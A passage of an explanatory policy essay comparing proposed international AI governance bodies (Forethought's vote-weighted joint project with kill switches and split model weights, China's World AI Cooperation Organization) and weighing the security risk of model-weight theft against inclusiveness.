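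Any joint AI project that bans rivals would depend on the supply of advanced chips in the same way. A chip factory is much harder to copy than a rocket, and the project might well be finished before anyone succeeded in copying one. But China is already trying, and it would have more reason to if the alternative were permanent exclusion from AI trade.

### Who would have a vote in an AI version

The ozone fund gave donors and recipients equal votes, whereas Forethought's 2026 plan would distribute votes by ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent, the other eight founders would share 15 percent, and all countries in good standing would share 10 percent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent, but only countries could vote. A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone.

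Major decisions, such as when to release a model or publish its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States could hold two-thirds of the votes alone. If companies, whose shares carry no votes, bought 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, only 78 points would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of them. The plan's draft treaty text includes only the first condition, so under that text the United States might be able to make even major decisions by itself.

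Countries in good standing would share their 10 percent stake, with half divided equally and half by population. If all of the roughly 185 countries outside the founding group qualified, India would own about 1 percent and Nigeria about 0.2 percent. Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would get seats on the board. Forethought expects the largest training runs to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. If the project cost that much, a 1 percent stake would come to $10 billion, or about 8 percent of Kenya's annual GDP.

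Forethought admits that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to have any international control. It compares the project with one run by the United States alone, and by that comparison Germany or Japan clearly gains. India's case is less clear. It would give up the option of building a frontier model, having refused in 1968 to give up the option of building nuclear weapons, and would get a token share in a project run by others.

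Some of the plan's other provisions would give the smaller founders more protection than their votes do. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and nobody could decrypt them without the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four could block decryption. Intelsat's members had no such protections. These provisions address the fear of a cut-off or a takeover better than any promise, as long as the switches work and the holders dare to use them.

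### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed a body meant for a much wider group of countries. Premier Li Qiang announced the World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 and warned that AI could become the "exclusive game" of a few countries and companies. Chinese officials presented the idea to representatives of more than 30 countries and suggested Shanghai as the headquarters.

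China's 2025 proposal had three aims: cooperation on innovation, a narrower gap between rich and poor countries in AI, and coordinated rules. China offered to share its experience and products, particularly with the Global South. The proposal named no founding members and set no voting rules, leaving the arrangements to talks with the countries that wanted to join. That openness may appeal to governments that had no part in earlier AI agreements, but the text did not guarantee them a vote.

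The proposal did not require limits on AI development, so neither its members nor China would have to stop training models. In this respect it is more like OpenAI's country partnerships than the joint frontier projects, although a government runs it and its rhetoric is about equality.

Like those partnerships, an unconditional Chinese offer would require the United States to give other states more in return for accepting any limit, at least while it competes with China.

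### The security objection

Every country that takes part in a frontier project adds staff who could leak its secrets and buildings that spies could enter. A commenter on *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* on the EA Forum, a discussion site, thought it would be "hard, if not impossible" to stop the technology spreading from a multilateral project, and that this alone could be enough to rule out the idea.

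A rough calculation supports the worry. Suppose each site holding a usable copy of the weights has a 2 percent chance of having it stolen in any year, independently of the others. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 percent with one site and about 60 percent with nine, one in each founding country. The 2 percent is invented, but the risk rises steeply with the number of sites for any similar figure.

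Intelsat is a limited precedent for jointly run AI projects. Armies set up their own classified satellites outside it, and American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Its members could leave the most sensitive technology out of the shared project and still have a good telephone network. An AI model's sensitive abilities are harder to separate from its ordinary ones, since a model that writes software for one bank can also look for security flaws in another bank's software.

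The first reply is to keep the group small. Forethought suggests that the problem would be manageable with only the countries in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, or with a few founders who have full access and a larger group who have less. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that inclusion may conflict with security, and they would also limit participation, letting all countries join the ban but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Their single site, perhaps in Singapore, would be cut off from the internet, and strictly vetted scientists would work there in separate compartments.

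Another reply is to use encryption to split the stored weights into pieces, so that a thief who robs one founder gets nothing useful. With a two-thirds rule, the thief would need six of the nine pieces. But a computer has to put the weights together to run the model, so this protects only the stored copy. Data centres that run the model would need hardware that keeps the weights sealed during use, and Forethought makes its own scheme conditional on technical feasibility.

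The most persuasive reply is that the risk of theft depends on what the project would replace. Several companies already hold frontier model weights, and each is a target. A joint project that closed five of these laboratories and used a single site would leave fewer targets than there are today, but one that spread complete copies of the weights across nine countries would leave more. A project that allowed outside development, such as the Frontier AI Collaborative, would add a target without removing any. A ban on outside development makes these plans hard to negotiate, but it could also make them safer than the current situation.

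All these safeguards work by giving most states less. A country outside the inner group would not see the weights or help train the model. It would buy access through a programming interface, as it can now. Under Forethought's plan, the members could also cut off such a country by declaring it no longer in good standing. This counts as a major decision, so the United States could not always make it alone, but a country like Nigeria would have at most about 0.2 percent of the votes.
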